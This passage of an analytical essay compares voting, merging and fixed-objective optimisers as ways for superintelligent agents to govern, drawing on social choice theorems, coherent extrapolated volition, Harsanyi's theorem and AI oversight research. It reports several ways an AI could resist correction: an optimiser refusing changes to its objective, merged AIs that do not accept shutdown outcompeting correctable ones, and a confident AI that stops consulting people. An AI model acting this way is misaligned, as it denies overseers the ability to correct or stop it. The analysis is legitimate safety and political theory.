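The argument from information goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. Suppose that an odd number of voters, $n$, choose between two options, one of which is better by a standard they all share. Each voter picks the better one with the same probability $p$, which is more than one half but less than 1, and the voters' errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

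$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

which rises towards 1 as voters join. If each is right 60% of the time, three voters are all right with probability 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 voters it is right about 98% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the same arithmetic works in reverse, and 101 voters get it right about 2% of the time.

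Goldstein and Salib think this argument will weaken in the far future, because individual predictions will be very accurate. The gain in accuracy from voting does shrink in percentage points, but if three agents are each right 99% of the time, a majority vote cuts the risk of a mistake from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400. That reduction could justify a vote on a plan that nobody can undo.

Independence is a bigger worry, although members can protect it by consulting different forecasters. If all 101 members rely on the same forecast, or are copies of one agent, their votes carry no more information than one vote. The theorem also doesn't help when members agree on the facts but disagree about who should get the units.

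### Leaders who need many supporters

Selectorate theory, which Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues set out in 2003, explains why leaders in democracies spend more on public goods. As Goldstein and Salib describe it, a leader wants to stay in power and needs the support of a "winning coalition", drawn from everyone who has a role in choosing the leader. The leader can buy that support with public goods or with private goods, which go only to the coalition. Private goods cost little to provide when the coalition is small and a lot when it is large.

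A leader can split one unit among $W$ supporters, which gives each of them $1/W$, or put it into the common project, which gives each of them 0.4. Supporters do better from private rewards when there are one or two of them, and from the project when there are three or more.

With three members, a majority is only two, so a leader would do best to ignore the project and share out the seized units. With five members holding 30 units each, a majority of three could seize all 150 units and take 50 each, but if the units go into the project, all five members get 60. No majority can get more than this for all its members. If $x$ units go into the project, the totals of any three members add up to at most $(150 - x) + 1.2x$, which is never more than 180, so they can't all get more than 60.

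The theory applies more directly to the faction leaders who assemble majorities and tell the AI what to do than to the AI itself, which has no office to lose if it only carries out votes. Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason for the mechanism to fail in the far future. It is weaker, though, if members value different public goods, since a project that only two members care about is close to a private reward.

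### How an excluded member can break a majority

In the original example, each of the three agents holds 30 units and would keep them without an agreement. If the AI proposes that everyone contributes everything, each agent would get 36 units, so all three should vote for it.

If members can also vote to take each other's units, A and B can seize C's holding, drop the project and split the 90 units between them. C can then offer A a better deal at B's expense, and so on.

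| Proposal | A | B | C | Who prefers it to the previous proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 36 | 36 | 36 | |
| A and B split the units | 45 | 45 | 0 | A and B |
| C makes A an offer | 50 | 0 | 40 | A and C |
| B makes C an offer | 20 | 25 | 45 | B and C |
| Equal sharing again | 36 | 36 | 36 | A and B |

Each proposal beats the one before it by two votes to one, and the sequence ends where it began. The majority has no settled preference, so the result depends on who makes the proposals and when the voting stops. If A controls the agenda, it can propose 45, 45, 0 and then 89, 0, 1. C will vote for the second proposal because 1 is better than nothing, so A goes from 36 to 89 in two votes.

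This trick works on members who don't look ahead. Superintelligent agents presumably would look ahead, so B might reject 45, 45, 0 if it expected A to betray it next. But B might also accept, for fear that A and C would otherwise make a deal first. An AI that drafts all the proposals would have the same power over the agenda as A, which is a good reason to let members make their own proposals.

A ban on seizing units doesn't remove the cycle. If members can vote only on contributions, A and B can make C contribute alone, which gives A, B and C totals of 42, 42 and 12. A and C prefer a plan in which B and C contribute everything and A nothing, for totals of 54, 24 and 24. B and C then prefer equal sharing.

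### What the theorems rule out

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that a better voting rule can't remove every problem of this kind. Suppose that two or more voters, but a finite number, rank at least three options. No rule for combining their rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- The result is always a complete and consistent group ranking, possibly with ties. If the group ranks $x$ at least as high as $y$, and $y$ at least as high as $z$, it ranks $x$ at least as high as $z$.
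- If every voter ranks $x$ above $y$, the group does too.
- The group's ranking of $x$ and $y$ depends only on how each voter ranks those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose strict preferences always become the group's.

Pairwise majority voting violates the second condition, as the cycle shows.

In the 1970s, Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a related result about honest voting. It covers rules that use no chance and pick a single winner from voters' reported rankings, where voters may rank the options in any order without ties. If at least three options can win and no voter can ever gain by reporting a false ranking, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that the same voter's favourite among the possible winners always wins. Human voters often can't work out which false ranking would help them, but superintelligent agents would be much better at it.

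Richard McKelvey's 1976 theorem concerns the agenda, meaning the sequence of proposals put to a vote. Options are points in a space of two or more dimensions, such as spending levels on two projects. Each voter prefers points closer to its own ideal and votes sincerely between proposals, with a simple majority deciding. Unless there is a point that no other can beat, some agenda leads from any point to any other, with each proposal beating the one before it. The division of 90 units doesn't fit these assumptions exactly, since each agent cares only about its own total, but a similar agenda can reach almost any division.

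Each known escape gives up one of the assumptions.

| Theorem | Escape | Assumption it drops | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrow | Vote only on questions where the options lie on a line and each voter prefers options nearer its favourite | Every combination of rankings is possible | Many questions have more than one dimension |
| Arrow | Give points for each place in a ranking | The ranking of two options ignores all others | A new option that can't win may change the winner |
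| Arrow | Add up utilities | The rule uses only rankings | Someone must compare one agent's utility with another's |
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite | Draw one member's ballot at random | The rule uses no chance | An extreme plan may win |
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite | Charge members for the losses their votes impose on others | Voters may have any ranking | Members must value plans in money, and groups can collude |
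| McKelvey | Require a large supermajority | A simple majority decides | A few members can block change |
| McKelvey | Vote on one issue at a time | Any proposal can face any other | Whoever divides up the issues gains power |

Limits on plans can achieve much of this in the example. If a rule requires all members to contribute the same amount $g$, each ends up with $30 + 0.2g$, so everyone votes to set $g$ at 30. That rule doesn't work if the members start with very different holdings.

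A more flexible limit guarantees each member at least 30, which is what each could get alone. A and B then do best by putting 75 units into the project, which gives everyone 30, and splitting the other 15 between themselves. A and B end up with 37.5 each, and C with 30. Cycles are still possible, but A and B each gain only 1.5 by exploiting C, instead of 9. Requiring all three votes would protect C completely, but it would also let A refuse to contribute when it holds 50 units, and the members would have to bargain again.

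### Experiments with AI-assisted deliberation

Members may not need a perfect voting rule if they can find plans that most of them support. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in 2024 with the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator. Across their studies, 5,734 participants in Britain wrote down their opinions on political questions in small groups. A language model drafted group statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election, then revised the winning statement in response to participants' critiques. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time.

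*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reviews findings that groups were less divided afterwards and approved of the revised statements more than the first ones, even after allowing for the extra time and effort. The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to their size, but the revised ones gave minority opinions too much weight. A mediator's drafting can therefore shift influence between members without any change in the voting rule.

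An experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project came closer to a vote on an AI's limits. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements proposing rules for a chatbot and cast more than 38,000 votes on them. The researchers trained one model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's own. The two did equally well on language and mathematics, and the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias on nine social dimensions. The organisers still had to turn the public's statements into principles they could use for training.

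Most such systems require participants to read, write and come back as a discussion develops, so *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the bottleneck and explores AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. *Agora* (2026) uses interviews to predict how amending a policy would change support for it. Superintelligent members would have less trouble with attention but might have more with conflicts of interest. These experiments hardly test such conflicts, because nobody who approved a group statement stood to lose 30 units by it.

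### Voting on plans that members cannot follow

Pooling members' judgements helps little if they can't judge the plans. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. He considers a superintelligent system with limited authority, which human institutions can override and must periodically reauthorise, and tests it against six requirements. He finds that it fails four of them for structural reasons, even if it tries to fulfil its mandate.

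Better design might fix two of these failures. A single system is a single point of failure, and its mandate tends to grow because voters who see it perform well keep giving it more to do. Each extension may be democratic, but the voters end up with little left to decide. Rost thinks the other two failures need new political theory. Citizens can't assess reasons they can't understand, and they can't effectively contest the decisions of a system that far outperforms them. He thinks the last two requirements, accountability and the ability to correct the system, depend on technical progress.

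He also argues that safeguards which normally back each other up would fail together. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its officials and replace them. These checks rely on someone outside the bank being able to tell whether it is doing well, and they are of little use if nobody can.

One objection is that Rost builds his conclusion into the test by taking his requirements from theories in which public reasons and democratic control are already necessary. He replies that the same requirements give mixed results for existing institutions, so they aren't designed to reject everything. That is fair, but someone who cares only about outcomes could still reject the requirements. Rost's stronger reply is that such people also need an independent way to tell good outcomes from bad ones, and that a much more capable system could influence the measures they use.

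The argument applies fully to humans who vote on a superintelligent AI's plans. It applies less to a society of superintelligent agents, whose members might understand the AI about as well as legislators understand a central bank. The problem would return if the AI improved much faster than the society's members, or if some members were ordinary humans.

Trusted AI advisers could narrow the gap. Goldstein and Salib mention a proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill to give citizens access to superintelligent advisers. An adviser could point out that a plan would leave a member's region without water in ten years, and show which forecast this came from. The member can understand that objection and vote on it without having the whole plan explained or following the calculations.

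How far this helps depends on whether the system's reasoning is opaque or incomprehensible, a distinction Rost draws. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, although its developer kept the method secret. The method was opaque, but people could have understood it if they had seen it. Reasoning is incomprehensible if people couldn't follow it even with full access. Rost accepts that if a superintelligent system's reasoning turns out to be merely opaque, the failure of public reasons becomes a technical problem. If advisers can break an argument into steps that members can check, it was only opaque. If no such steps exist, members have to take the adviser's word.

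Members then need a reason to trust the adviser, and they may be no better at judging it than at judging the planner. davidad warns that reading a language model's account of a formal specification can't replace understanding the specification, because such accounts are often untrue. Advisers that share the planner's training may also share its mistakes. Members can reduce these risks by using advisers from different developers, rewarding them for finding errors in each other's advice, and checking the advisers' past forecasts against what happened. Past forecasts are least informative about unprecedented plans, so members would have good reason to approve those plans in small, reversible steps.

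## The case for a single optimiser with a fixed objective

Once a fixed-objective optimiser is running, the other agents have no plans to study, no majorities to fear and no way to stop it.

Few writers defend this arrangement in its strict form. Bostrom argues for a single decision-maker but leaves open what its goals are and who may change them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky came closer in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), where he asked what goal to give a superintelligence that nobody could overrule afterwards, but he wanted that goal to be able to rewrite itself. Anyone defending the strict form therefore has to show that a single decision-maker would be useful, what its aim should be, and why nobody should be able to change that aim.

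### Wars, races and competition for growth

If A and B each spend 10 units on weapons aimed at the other, neither becomes safer, and each has 20 units left instead of 30. Both would rather disarm, but a treaty helps only if each can check that the other isn't arming in secret. Under a singleton, neither has a rival to arm against. Bostrom puts arms races first among the problems that may have no solution in a world with many independent powers, and notes that they use up resources even when no war follows.

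A race for distant resources could waste far more. Suppose a star system is worth 100 to whichever of two ships gets there first, and a ship can go faster by burning more fuel. In the usual game-theoretic model, two equally matched ships together burn fuel worth 100 on average, as much as the prize is worth. An optimiser would send one ship at an economical speed. Bostrom cites a 1998 model by Hanson, which predicts that without a singleton, colonists would burn up the "cosmic commons" in this way.

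Competition can also change which agents exist. Suppose that A and B start out equal and that every unit they reinvest becomes two units in the next period. A reinvests everything, while B spends a tenth of its holdings each period on music. After 50 periods, B owns about half a percent of the total. Competition of this kind would leave most resources with agents that have no use for music, friendship or play, which may be much of what makes a future worth having. Bostrom sees no firm reason to expect evolution to lead to good outcomes, and suggests that a singleton could change which traits evolution favours. The singleton might, for example, tax or cap A's growth.

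This argument is weaker for agents that live indefinitely, because B could reinvest everything for 50 periods and play its music afterwards. But B would need some assurance that the competition will eventually end, which a singleton could provide.

All of these benefits depend on the ruler being good. If a state adopts a ruinous economic system, its neighbours overtake it, some of its people leave, and reformers can point to better examples abroad. Bostrom warns that none of this would help under a bad singleton, though a good one might deliberately keep a variety of societies inside it as a safeguard. In an earlier mailing-list message, Bostrom (1998) wrote that his concept concerned global efficiency but did not specify what the efficiency was for.

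### Why put the objective beyond anyone's reach

If a ruling AI takes orders, every faction has a strong reason to seek the power to give them. A faction that can't win a vote may try to change who counts as a member, control the agenda or gain access to the machine, and it can keep trying for as long as the AI exists. A fixed objective limits this struggle to the period before the system starts, because there is no later ruler who could corrupt it.

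The optimiser would defend its own objective against changes. Suppose it values only the common project, and C asks it to value music as well. The optimiser forecasts that, after the change, it would spend some units on music and fewer on the project. That outcome is worse by its present objective, so it refuses. Yudkowsky described this behaviour in an AI with a constant utility function, but he saw it as a problem to solve, because an AI would protect its programmers' mistakes in the same way.

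A fixed objective could also make founders willing to hand over their power. In the earlier example, where A holds 50 units and B and C hold 20 each, A does well out of a bargain but badly under majority rule. A might transfer its units to a common ruler on agreed terms, but only if B and C can't later vote to change them. Each founder can promise not to try, but a superintelligent agent may find a way to evade its promise. If the ruler takes no instructions from anyone, the founders don't have to rely on each other's promises, as long as the ruler's objective stays the same when it upgrades itself.

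### Coherent extrapolated volition

Under Yudkowsky's objective, the AI would work out what people would want on reflection, because he didn't trust anyone to write down a list of what is good. His first example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is really in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

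Coherent extrapolated volition applies this idea to everyone alive. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

1. The AI models each person's mind in as much detail as it needs for a forecast.
2. It works out what each person would want if they knew more and thought faster.
3. It takes account of who people wish they were. If Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but firmly believes that hatred never justifies killing, the AI doesn't count the killing as something Fred wants.
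4. It models people growing and arguing together, because people change one another's minds.
5. It checks how reliable the results are. Yudkowsky calls unpredictability "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle". "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.
6. It looks for wishes that agree. This isn't a simple majority vote, since a strong and settled wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about.
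7. If the results are too chaotic, the AI doesn't guess. It leaves the problem open and calls a programmer, or shuts down.
8. Otherwise, the result decides what should replace the procedure. This could be another AI, a legislature or a constitution.

Yudkowsky began to doubt the sixth step before he finished the essay. If people have to compromise on everything, they may never agree to replace a bad rule for compromising, so he no longer wanted such rules in the starting code unless they allowed large changes.

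Because of the last step, the objective is fixed only at the start. Yudkowsky wrote in a mailing list message that humanity's collective volition might choose to change its own procedure, or to write something other than an AI. People couldn't make such changes just by voting, though. The AI would give their present decisions some weight but could override them if it predicted that people would later be horrified by the result. Yudkowsky expected direct votes to take over gradually as people became wise enough to choose what they would want on reflection.

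The main argument for this indirect approach comes from moral history. Slavery once seemed normal to many people, and a superintelligence built on their list of principles might have preserved it forever. A list written today could contain mistakes as bad and as hard for its authors to see. Yudkowsky also thought that programmers deserve no more say than anyone else, and that rival groups would have less reason to fight over who builds the AI if they would all build the same one. He imagined al-Qaeda programmers asking themselves what they would advise an atheist building a superintelligence to do. They would tell him to consult all of humanity rather than trust his present opinions, and he would give them the same advice.

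Each side can accept coherent extrapolated volition because it expects reflection to prove its own view right. They can't all be correct, so a group that learned the answer in advance might go back to fighting. Hibbard (2005), in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, complained that the theory discounts the politics that comes before the AI. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists two other problems: the procedure would be extremely hard to implement, and human values may not converge.

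Yudkowsky accepted that 80% of humanity might use the procedure to disenfranchise the other 20%. He refused to rule this out with a bill of rights because he thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong. He gave a similar answer to people who wanted the AI to give each individual their own wish. A collective procedure can decide to leave individuals alone, but if the AI only consults individuals separately, they have no way to choose a collective procedure later.

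For agents that are already superintelligent, the second step would settle fewer disagreements. If B opposed the common project because it had misjudged the benefits, better information would change its mind. But if A wants more units for itself, it may still want them no matter how much it knows or how long it thinks. The optimiser then needs a rule for combining wishes that still conflict.

### Harsanyi's theorem

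In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that a few assumptions leave only one kind of rule. He considered a fixed group of agents and an observer who ranks outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, on the group's behalf. Here the optimiser is the observer. The assumptions are:

- Each agent ranks gambles by their expected utility. This requires complete and consistent preferences with no sudden jumps as probabilities change. It also requires what *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* calls independence: if one prospect is better than another, mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both doesn't change which is better.
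- The optimiser's preferences meet the same conditions.
- If every agent is indifferent between two gambles, the optimiser is indifferent too.

The optimiser's score must then be a weighted sum of the agents' utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to its choices. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, puts this by calling the observer's utility function "affine" in the individuals' functions. For three agents, it looks like this:

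$$W = w_A u_A + w_B u_B + w_C u_C + k.$$

If two gambles give A, B and C the same expected utilities, every agent is indifferent between them, so by the third assumption the optimiser is too. Its score $W$ can therefore depend only on the three expected utilities.

If a fair coin decides between a gamble that gives the agents expected utilities of (60, 20, 10) and one that gives them (20, 40, 30), each agent's expected utility is the average of its two numbers, which gives (40, 30, 20). The optimiser also ranks gambles by expected score, so its score for (40, 30, 20) must be halfway between its scores for the two original gambles. The same reasoning applies to any pair of gambles and any odds, with the averages weighted by the odds. A function that always gives an average the average score has a graph with no curves or corners, so the optimiser's score must be a weighted sum of the agents'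 expected utilities plus a constant. If the optimiser must also prefer whatever is better for someone and worse for nobody, we can choose weights that are all positive.

The theorem rules out many objectives that sound attractive. Suppose the optimiser cares only about the agent with the lowest total. It can give each of three agents 20 for certain, or hold a draw in which one of them, chosen at random, gets 90 and the others get nothing. All three prefer the draw, because it gives each of them 30 on average. The optimiser still chooses 20 each, because the draw would leave two agents with nothing. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* argues that any AI meant to serve everyone should maximise a weighted sum, because under any other rule it might do something that everyone opposes.

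Someone who cares about equality can reject the assumption that the optimiser should rank gambles by expected utility. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond gave an example with a single indivisible prize. If all the agents value the prize equally and the optimiser gives them equal weight, it is indifferent between giving the prize to A and drawing lots. Most people would say that drawing lots is fairer, but an optimiser that preferred to draw lots would violate the independence axiom.

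The economist Amartya Sen objected instead that Harsanyi had found a convenient way to represent the observer's preferences, with little ethical significance. Treating an agent's utility as a measure of how well its life is going requires a further argument. In *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) respond by starting from a separate ranking of riskless options by the sum of people's utilities. They show that any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions evaluates outcomes by a weighted version of that sum. This gives the theorem more ethical content, but someone still has to choose the weights.

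Real agents may also be unable to rank some pairs of options. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences* (Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, 2015) extends the result to this case and gets a set of utilitarian rules instead of a single one. An optimiser that has to act would still need some way to choose among them.

### How much depends on the weights

Suppose the three agents' weights in the running example add up to 1. A unit in the common project gives each agent 0.4, so it adds 0.4 to the optimiser's score whatever the weights are. A unit that A spends privately adds $w_A$. If each agent holds 30 units and the weights are equal, a private unit adds only 1/3, so the optimiser puts all 90 units into the project and each agent gets 36. A unanimous vote would give the same result, but with the optimiser nobody needs to negotiate or vote.

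Suppose that the optimiser can also move units from one agent to another. A small change in the weights can then change everything.

| Weights of A, B and C | What the optimiser does | Totals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | Puts every unit into the project | 36, 36, 36 |
| 0.39, 0.305, 0.305 | Puts every unit into the project | 36, 36, 36 |
| 0.41, 0.295, 0.295 | Gives every unit to A | 90, 0, 0 |

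Once A's weight exceeds 0.4, a unit is always worth more in A's hands than in the project. If the optimiser can only set contributions, A keeps its 30 units while B and C contribute theirs, so A ends up with 54 and B and C with 24 each. The change is abrupt because the example assumes that the ninetieth unit is worth as much to A as the first. If extra units became less valuable, the optimiser would shift resources to A more gradually.

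Even equal weights don't guarantee equal treatment, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. If A reports all its scores doubled, its effective weight is 0.5, against 0.25 for each of the others, and it gets everything. The builders have to put all the scores on a common scale first, and there are many ways to do this. A can also gain weight by making a copy that cares only about A's total. If the optimiser gives all four agents equal weight, half of the total weight is then on A. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* avoids this by assuming a fixed population with fixed preferences, partly because the alternative would reward agents for creating, destroying or modifying others. A society that wants this protection has to fix its list of members when the optimiser starts.

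### Merging by agreement

If the agents chose to create an optimiser, nobody would have to impose one. In *trade or merge?*, the software engineer Wei Dai (2008) compares AIs with companies that want to cooperate. Two companies can trade, which means bargaining, enforcing contracts and missing some good deals because each side hides information. Or they can merge, which avoids some of these problems but creates another, because the merged firm's managers and employees have interests of their own.

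Dai argues that AIs could merge without this last drawback. They would build a new AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions, and transfer all their information and property to it. Each original AI would have to verify the new one's objective only once, during construction, which seems much easier than finding out what code an existing AI is really running. Dai concludes that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. Minds that can't merge could rewrite themselves to share one utility function, with a trusted third party checking that they comply. That process might stop when two groups are left, since there would be no third party.

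The parties would still have to agree on the weights. In the case where A holds 50 units and B and C hold 20 each, the bargain left A with a gain of 3.3 and the others with gains of 4.4 each. The weights that match this bargain are inversely proportional to the gains, so they are 0.4 for A and 0.3 each for B and C. If the optimiser can set contributions but can't move units between agents, it puts everything that B and C hold into the project. But each of A's units adds exactly 0.4 to the score whether A keeps it or contributes it, so the weights don't determine how much A contributes.

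| A contributes | Totals of A, B and C | Optimiser's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66, 16, 16 | 36 |
| 21.1 | 53.3, 24.4, 24.4 | 36 |
| 50 | 36, 36, 36 | 36 |

With these weights, the bargain gets the highest score, but it ties with other outcomes, including one that leaves B and C with 16 each, less than they had before the merger. The founders could tell the optimiser to break ties by choosing 21.1, but this would work only if the tie were exact. If the project turned out to give each agent 0.41 per unit instead of 0.4, the optimiser would take all 50 of A's units and leave A with 36.9.

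Dai raised the general problem in the discussion of *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*. In the example, one AI wants most of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning a war. Both would prefer a fair coin toss to the war. But an optimiser that maximises expected utility cannot strictly prefer the coin toss to both certain outcomes, because the toss's expected utility lies between theirs.

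One reply was to toss the coin before building the optimiser. In the running example, the founders could hold a draw with a 42% chance of building an optimiser with equal weights, which gives everyone 36, and a 58% chance of building one that gives A a weight of 0.45, for totals of 66, 16 and 16. On average they get 53.3, 24.4 and 24.4, exactly as in the bargain. Dai found this unsatisfying because the agents choose the outcome entirely before the optimiser exists. The agents would also have to give up their units before they know the result, because whoever loses the draw is worse off than without a merger.

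Other critics doubt that AIs will have utility functions that can be extracted and averaged. An AI's goals may be spread through a neural network and tangled with everything else it has learned. A defender can answer that AIs whose goals are easy to separate would cooperate better and outcompete the rest, but this assumes that such a design would not make them much less capable. Merging also requires each party to show what it could do without a deal. An agent with a secret weapon would want its goals to get more weight because of the weapon, but might lose its advantage by revealing it.

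Dai later drew out two consequences in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*. First, AIs that merge would need no laws to keep the peace among themselves, so humans couldn't rely on sharing those laws for protection. Hanson had suggested that humans could live safely among far more capable robots this way, as retirees do in a foreign country. Second, an AI that lets humans shut it down or change its goals seemingly can't merge with one that doesn't. If merging brings large advantages, competition would then work against the AIs that humans can still correct.

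### When the merging parties disagree about facts

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. In 2008 Dai proposed averaging the parties' beliefs in the same way as their utilities. Andrew Critch and the computer scientist Stuart Russell showed in 2017 why this can be a bad deal for everyone.

Suppose that A and B merge and have to divide a territory. Each scores the whole territory at 10, half of it at 7 and none of it at 0. A is 80% sure that a nearby star is stable, while B is 80% sure that it isn't. They could bet the territory on the star, with A getting everything if it is stable and B getting everything if it isn't. Each expects to score 8 from the bet, compared with 7 from half the territory. But an optimiser that averages their beliefs gives the star a 50% chance of being stable, so it expects the bet to score only 5 for each of them. It therefore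 divides the territory in half, although A and B both preferred the bet.

Critch and Russell showed that to be Pareto-efficient by the parties' own beliefs, an optimiser must multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the optimiser has since observed. If A and B start with equal weights and the star proves stable, A's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and B's becomes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Rescaled to add up to 1, these are 0.8 and 0.2, so A gets the territory.

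So the weights change over time, even if the rule for changing them is fixed. After three independent observations that each favour A by four to one, A's weight is 64 times B's. B agreed to this rule because it expected its own weight to grow. By the time it learns otherwise, it has almost no influence left, and a fixed-objective optimiser won't restore any of it. An agent that forecasts badly could therefore lose its whole share of the future, even if its aims are as reasonable as anyone's.

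The discussion of Harsanyi's theorem and CEV includes a possible solution. The optimiser will be a better forecaster than any of the founders, so they could ask it to do what they would want if they knew its probabilities. They would then have nothing to bet on. This works if the founders trust the same forecaster before they merge, but if they start from very different assumptions, they may disagree about which forecaster to trust.

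### Objectives that leave something out

The main objection to a fixed objective is that people will forget to include something. Yudkowsky imagines human values as a sum of 245 parts, only ten of which the programmers transfer to the AI. The AI then pursues those ten and completely ignores the rest. For example, it might keep everyone from harm by taking away their liberty.

To put numbers on this, suppose that A, B and C value the common project and also value wilderness, which consists of units that nobody uses. If $w$ of the 90 units stay wild and the rest go into the project, each agent gets

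$$u = 0.4\,(90 - w) + 4\sqrt{w}.$$

The builders mention only the project in the objective.

| Wild units | From the project | From the wilderness | Each agent's true total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81 | 3.6 | 36 | 39.6 |
| 25 | 26 | 20 | 46 |
| 0 | 36 | 0 | 36 |

If the optimiser starts with 81 units of wilderness, everyone benefits at first, because a larger project is worth more than the wilderness it replaces. After 65 units have gone into the project, each further unit makes everyone worse off. The optimiser's own score keeps rising, so it continues until no wilderness is left, and everyone ends up worse off than at the start.

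Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved in 2020 that this pattern is general in a model where people value several features of the world that compete for limited resources. The AI's objective includes only some of these features. If the AI keeps improving its score and reaches a steady state, it pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible level. They also found the exact conditions under which continued optimisation of any such objective makes people's true utility arbitrarily low. Roughly, this happens when the gains from the included features eventually become too small to make up for the losses in the omitted ones.

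The model assumes that every omitted feature takes resources the AI could use for something else. If the project needed clean rivers, the optimiser would protect the rivers even though nobody told it to. But it would protect them only as much as the project required, and a very capable optimiser might find a substitute.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell considered two remedies. In the first, people update the objective as they notice what it omits. This works in the model, but the objective is no longer fixed. In the second, the AI improves the named features only in ways that leave the omitted ones unchanged. In the example, it would have to keep all 81 wild units, so each agent would stay at 39.6 instead of reaching 46. The AI would also need some way to recognise what it must leave unchanged.

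A related idea is to make the AI optimise less. In 2016 Jessica Taylor described a "quantilizer", which takes the range of plans that a trusted planner might propose and picks at random from, for example, the best 10% as judged by its objective. This makes any plan at most ten times as likely as it was under the trusted planner, so a one-in-a-million chance of choosing a plan that destroys the wilderness becomes at most one in 100,000. In a multipolar world, an AI that holds back like this might lose to one that doesn't. A singleton has no rivals, so caution is less risky for it. But it would make many choices over a long future, and the small risks would add up.

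An optimiser that was uncertain about its objective would have a reason to ask people before acting and to let them stop it. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues modelled this in 2016. Suppose an AI wants whatever people want but isn't sure what that is. It thinks a plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to them and a 40% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the expected value is 2. If it first asks people who know the answer, and drops the plan when they object, the expected value is 6.

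This incentive shrinks as the AI learns. When it is 99.9% sure that the plan is good, asking gains only 0.01, and a short delay could lose more than that. Not asking is harmless if the AI is right. But its uncertainty protects people only from mistakes it already considers possible. If it never considered that people might value wilderness, it could become very confident about the wrong objective and stop asking.

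Coherent extrapolated volition is meant to answer this objection. The builders wouldn't have to remember to list wilderness, because the AI would learn from people's minds that they value it. But the builders would still have to define whose minds count and what it means to extrapolate them, and a mistake in either definition could affect everything at once. Yudkowsky warned that calling a program a "volition-extrapolating dynamic" doesn't make it one, since someone could give the same name to a program that replaces a person with a potted plant and decodes the movements of its leaves.

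As a safeguard, Yudkowsky suggested a "Last Judge", someone tolerant and broad-minded who could only approve or reject the predicted outcome before the AI was started for good. Until then, the programmers could also switch the system off, but they couldn't steer it, and he would allow them about three attempts. The judge could reject an obvious failure, such as a solar system full of tiny smiling faces. Less obvious failures would be harder to identify, because Yudkowsky expected even a good future to horrify present people in some ways, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified people in 1800.

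## Arrangements that combine the three

Several of the proposals described so far already mix deals, votes and standing rules.

| Proposal | Deals settle | Votes settle | A standing rule settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krier's bargaining agents | Local conflicts, such as which trucks use a street | Who starts with which rights | That nobody may do certain things, such as release a pathogen |
| Hanson's futarchy | What each policy would probably do, through bets | How to measure national welfare | That a policy becomes law if bettors expect it to raise the measure |
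| davidad's architecture | Which principles and outcomes to aim for | Whether to accept the plan | That no plan may lead to certain terrible outcomes |

These rules can all be less rigid than an optimiser's fixed objective. A legislature could repeal Krier's bans, for example. Other combinations allow less to be changed by a vote, so it matters a great deal who enforces the rules.

### Markets, elections and entrenched rights

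In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib propose keeping the mixture that rich democracies already have. Markets would allocate goods, and elected governments would step in where markets fail, for example by taxing pollution, breaking up monopolies, paying for public goods and moving money from rich to poor. Rights to property, contract, speech and voting would set the rules for both. An ordinary majority could not change some rules, probably including limits on creating AI voters to win elections.

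In one proposal, humans and AIs are spread over a vast number of planets, with federated levels of government that demand less of their members the wider they reach. One planet might govern itself with little outside interference, while a much larger region agrees only to the ground rules its members need for peaceful relations. Distance makes something like this hard to avoid, since a signal takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way and no planet could wait that long for the result of a vote.

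Goldstein and Salib go through the standard arguments for markets and democracy one at a time. Markets gather information, allocate goods and encourage innovation. Democracy pools information, provides public goods, makes promises credible, corrects errors and helps people with different values to compromise. For each argument, they ask whether transformative AI, explosive industrial growth or the settlement of space would make its assumptions about the world false.

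They find that the argument for voting from pooled information gets weaker, but the one from error correction gets stronger. Voters can correct errors without knowing which policy is best, as long as they notice that things are going badly and remove whoever is in charge. This matters more when the future is harder to predict and a bad ruler could live for thousands of years.

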